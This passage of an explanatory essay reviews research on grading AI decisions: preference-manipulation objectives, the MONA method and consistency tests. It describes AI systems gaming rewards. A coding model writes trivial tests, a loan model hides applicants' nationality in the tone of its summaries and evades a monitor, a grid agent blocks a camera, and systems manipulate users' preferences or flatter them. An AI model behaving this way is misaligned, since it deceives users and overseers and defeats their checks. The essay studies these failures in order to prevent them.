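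Silver and Sutton's example of an agent rewarded based on atmospheric carbon dioxide levels has a different weakness. The level changes slowly and depends on billions of people, so we could learn almost nothing about the agent's contribution by measuring it. To reward the agent fairly, somebody would have to estimate what the level would have been without it.

Using satisfaction as the final check also assumes that the system has not shaped the user's standards, but a persuasive assistant may shape them over several years.

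### Alice, Bob and Derek

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines mathematically what happens when a rater's preferences change. In the opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might have learned that soothing her worries about health is easier than improving her diet. Alice would end up content, but in a way that would have horrified her at the start.

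In their model, a system acts in a series of steps, and each step has a value to the person. That value depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change the state. A developer therefore has to choose which state to use for the evaluation. The choice amounts to a choice of judgment date:

- Initial reward values every step as the person would have valued it at the start.
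- Real-time reward values each step as the person values it at that moment.
- Final reward values every step, including the earliest, as the person values it at the end.

Their main example concerns Bob. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He doesn't want to see them, so the first showing is worth −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each showing is worth +100 to him. If the system stops, he goes back to his old self. Counting a step in which it leaves him alone as 0, the totals for showing him conspiracy theories at every step are:

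| Number of steps | Initial reward | Real-time reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | −200 | 0 | +200 |
| 5 | −500 | +300 | +500 |

Leaving Bob alone throughout scores 0 on every measure. A system trained on initial reward will therefore leave him alone, and one trained on final reward will convert him at the first opportunity. If the system is trained on real-time reward, its choice depends on the horizon, because converting Bob scores below 0 over one step, 0 over two, and above 0 over three or more. All three measures score the same events, so their disagreement doesn't come from a factual mistake about what the system did.

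Carroll and colleagues regard standard RLHF as similar to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. On this view, flattery is a predictable result of when people give their ratings. Hindsight feedback does not remove this problem, because a longer wait also gives the system more time to change what the rater wants.

Initial reward looks safest in Bob's case only because he started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, a system trained on initial reward would keep him one, an effect Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. If he changed his mind by chance, the system would try to change it back.

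A system that maximizes initial reward can also make someone miserable. Derek, a character adapted from Parfit, has a great ambition to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He will not pursue it without encouragement, and once he is a poet he will hate it. The system that scores best by his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although by then he values each further step at −10.

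### Eight objectives and a reply

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose. "Inaction" here means that the system does nothing, which is their counterfactual.

| Objective | What the system tries to achieve | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The best total, with each step valued at the time | It often pays to change the person |
| Final reward | The best total by the person's last preferences | Earlier objections don't count, so almost any influence can pay |
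| Initial reward | The best total by the person's first preferences | Lock-in, and possibly misery |
| Natural shifts reward | The best total by the preferences the person would have had under inaction | No credit for helping people improve on those preferences, and some harmful influence can still pay |
| Constrained real-time reward | The best real-time total that leaves the person's development unchanged | There may be little or nothing the system can do |
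| Myopic reward | The best next step | The system is less capable, and some influence still works in one step |
| Privileged reward | The best total by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose them, and the system may still push the person away from them |
| ParetoUD | Only conduct that every possible version of the person finds at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

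ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, has a second condition. The system must choose qualifying conduct that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

They use clickbait to explain why a short horizon isn't enough. A misleading headline gets more clicks today but makes people trust the site less afterwards. A system that looks only one step ahead will use it, whereas a system with a longer horizon can learn that the lost trust outweighs the extra clicks. With Bob, a longer horizon had the opposite effect and made manipulation worthwhile. So no horizon prevents every kind of harmful influence.

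These examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the developer knows exactly what a person would want in every state. Real developers know much less, so their problem is harder. The analysis still leaves some room for optimism, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without having solved these problems.

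The hardest problem is that the numbers don't show whether an influence is good. Suppose Bob is a reluctant piano pupil whose first lesson is worth −100 to him, but who comes to love the later ones. The sums are identical to those in the conspiracy theory case, and ParetoUD forbids both for the same reason, yet many people would want the teacher to persist. To tell the cases apart, we need to know how Bob changed, for example whether somebody deceived him and whether he could have stopped.

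In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that developers regulate how AI systems influence people's preferences instead of treating those preferences as a fixed target. Under their proposal, preferences should stay coherent as they change, rest on good evidence, be free of manipulation and be ones that people endorse on reflection. These standards would allow many piano lessons but, if the conspiracy theories are false, would rule out Bob's conversion.

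The proposal describes what people object to better than any of the eight objectives does, but it is much harder to turn into a reward. It also still requires choosing a date. A convinced conspiracy theorist may endorse his views on reflection, so somebody has to decide whether to count his reflection from before or after he was converted.

Kanwal and Tran also collect psychological evidence relevant to any system that asks people to rate decisions later. After choosing between two options, people often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially when they had no strong preference beforehand. Someone who follows an assistant's advice may therefore rate the advice more highly later for reasons unrelated to its quality. People also respond differently to the same medical treatment depending on whether they hear about survival or death. How a rating question is worded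 can therefore affect the answer, and several ratings from one person are not independent measurements.

### Rewarding the overseer's forecast

If later grades are slow and open to manipulation, a developer can grade a decision when it is made instead. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, presents a way to do this. It addresses reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by acting in ways its designers would not want. In the most worrying kind, which takes several steps, the system takes an early action that looks harmless but helps it cheat later.

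Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, the reward for an action is

immediate reward + overseer's approval,

where the approval is a forecast of how useful the action will be later. Nothing that happens afterwards changes it. The system can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance.

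Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three artificial settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. The MONA model earned a lower reward in training, but its programs did better on proper tests it had not seen.

In the second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan using only its summary. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh woman and doubtfully for an English one. A monitoring program did not detect this.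 The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

The third was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Ordinary training over a long enough horizon taught the agent to block the camera with one box and score twice, but MONA training did not.

In a further experiment in the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with a result by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and using the copy's score as the approval. The cheating came back because the model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what it leads to.

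This is nearly the opposite of Silver and Sutton's advice. Part of the conflict disappears because the methods are meant to prevent different errors. The shop assistant that invented an 8K television cheated in a single step, with a claim that the customer believed. MONA doesn't prevent this, as Farquhar and colleagues admit, and it even gives a system a reason to mislead its overseer about how well an action will turn out. Hindsight feedback helps there because it is given after the truth is known. But the loan model's method produced good results, so checking the results would only have encouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues would deal with single-step cheating by other means and avoid hindsight feedback for very capable future systems.

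MONA gives up discoveries that the overseer can't foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who rewarded moves by how good they looked would have discouraged it. MONA also fails to correct the overseer's mistakes. A panel of chemists in 1928 would have approved CFCs, and under MONA the results of using them in refrigerators for thirty years would not have changed that grade.

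Overseers can put more effort into their forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues suggest commissioning a research team or opening a prediction market, in which people bet on how useful an action will be. But the traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary, expect the model to score well and bid up its approval without telling anyone why. Each improvement in information about results also brings back some of the incentive to cheat. At the extreme, if the overseer waits to see what happened and uses that as the forecast, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor by simpler means.

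### Testing choices without looking at results

A developer can also check whether a system's choices are consistent with one another. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, argues that an answer key is often the wrong way to assess decisions. If the key records outcomes, it mixes skill with luck. If it records correct choices, experts have to write it, which is expensive, and they may disagree.

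His alternative measures how reliably someone picks the option with the highest expected value, given their own beliefs and values. With two options, A and B, the probability of choosing A is

e^(α × value of A) ÷ (e^(α × value of A) + e^(α × value of B)),

where the values are expected values on a scale from 0 to 1, and α measures sensitivity to them. Suppose A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.4. Someone with an α of 0 chooses at random and picks A half the time. At 10 they pick A 88% of the time, and at 30 almost always. Statistical methods can then estimate α from many choices. Helzner tried this on two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with insurance claims and bets on coloured balls. He varied a setting that makes a model's answers more or less random, and found a structured effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task.

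The test doesn't depend on outcomes, so it can be done on the day of the decision. It also doesn't cover most of what people want to know about an old decision. The marsh council would pass because it chose the option with the highest expected value by its own figures, regardless of whether its engineers should have dug deeper or whether the birds mattered. In Helzner's simulations, even a realistic number of choices revealed little about the beliefs and values behind them. A high score therefore shows that a system pursues something consistently, which is reassuring only if we have other reasons to trust its beliefs and goals.

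### Recording what the system knew

Every grading date has a serious weakness, so developers need habits that limit the damage. The easiest is to record each important decision at the time, along with the information the system had, the options it considered, its forecasts and the model version. FutureWorld already stores most of this for its forecasts, because it could not calculate the reward otherwise.

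Such a record helps a later judge avoid hindsight bias. It also preserves the rejected options, so an auditor could notice the cheaper dishwasher that the customer in the simulated shop never heard about.

The loan experiment shows the limit of this practice. The model's written summaries of its reasons left out the one that mattered, the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues discovered this by changing only the nationality on an application and checking whether the decision changed. Developers can repeat such a test years later only if they have kept the model as well as its explanations.

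### Grading at several stated dates

A developer can also fix several judgment dates in advance and ask the system for a forecast at each. Suppose that Tennessee had consulted two AI advisers in 2009 about its pre-kindergarten programme. Each gives the probability that children offered a place will be ahead of the others at four dates:

| Date | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 | Result | Brier penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
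| End of the pre-kindergarten year | 90% | 90% | Ahead | 0.01 and 0.01 |
| Third grade | 60% | 30% | Behind | 0.36 and 0.09 |
| Sixth grade | 60% | 30% | Behind | 0.36 and 0.09 |
| Earnings in their mid-twenties | 55% | 55% | Not yet known | Open |

The forecasts are invented, and the results are for maths. After one year the two advisers have the same total penalty, but by sixth grade the first has 0.73 and the second 0.19. One programme is too little evidence to choose between them, but a few hundred such forecasts would be enough.

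Forecasts are easier to combine than ratings of conduct. Bob's five steps scored −500, +300 and +500 at the three dates, which averages to +100, so a developer who used the average would train the system to convert him. It would be better to have a person find out why an action looks good at one date and terrible at another before anyone uses the score for training. Refusing to reward anything with mixed grades would be too strict, since it would penalise piano lessons and most vaccinations.

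Collecting grades at several dates takes time and money, and many of the later grades are never collected. Even in the two-week browser-extension study, most conversations never got a second rating.

### Leaving grades open

The remaining practice is to treat each grade as provisional. FutureWorld could keep its unanswered questions and fill in the rewards a week or a month later, though Han and colleagues leave this to future work. In the product-launch example, filling in the later rewards would add back the 20 late failures and correct the forecast from 75% to 60%.

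Reopening a grade is safest when a new fact has emerged, such as that a television lacked 8K, and riskier when only the rater has changed. If developers ask Bob again after his conversion, he will approve of everything the system did. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining a system on new ratings may not undo lock-in, because people who have been influenced may ask for more of the same. Developers should therefore record why a grade changed and look for evidence from people the system has not influenced, ideally a randomised control group.

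Sometimes a new standard should replace the old one, as reproductive rights rightly replaced population control. But the people responsible for the system should adopt the new standard openly and give their reasons, rather than let the ratings gradually shift toward it.

Revising a model's grade can change how the next model is trained, but it can't undo the effects of the first model, which may already have advised millions of people.

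### Training cannot wait decades

A company that waited until 2046 to grade the advice its AI system gives today would probably be grading a model it had retired long before. After that, grades could arrive every day, but they would always be for systems twenty years old. The situations might also be out of date, since career advice from 2026 may be a poor guide to good advice in 2046.

Developers therefore have to train mainly on early evidence. A surrogate index can improve that evidence, but only if they have long enough records of similar cases. Early evidence is good enough for shopping, software and tomorrow's weather, because most of the important consequences appear quickly. But for advice on a pension system or a new chemical, a reward calculated within a month mostly measures how things looked at the start.

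Grades that come too late to train the system being graded are still useful. They can show which early signals were misleading and how far to trust forecasts over a given period. If a company finds that its systems are well calibrated at one month but badly overconfident at five years, it has a good reason to let them act alone on one-month questions but not on five-year ones.

Record-keeping should come first among the three practices, because it is inexpensive and nobody in 2046 can reconstruct what information a deleted model had in 2026. Grading at several dates is worth the extra cost when a decision affects many people or is hard to reverse. Revision depends on both, because a later judge needs the original record and a reason to look at it again.

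None of this would have caught the damage from CFCs in 1928, when no early measurement pointed to the ozone layer. For decisions like that, developers and governments instead have to limit how fast and how widely they act on a system's advice, so that they still have time to change course when the first bad results appear.
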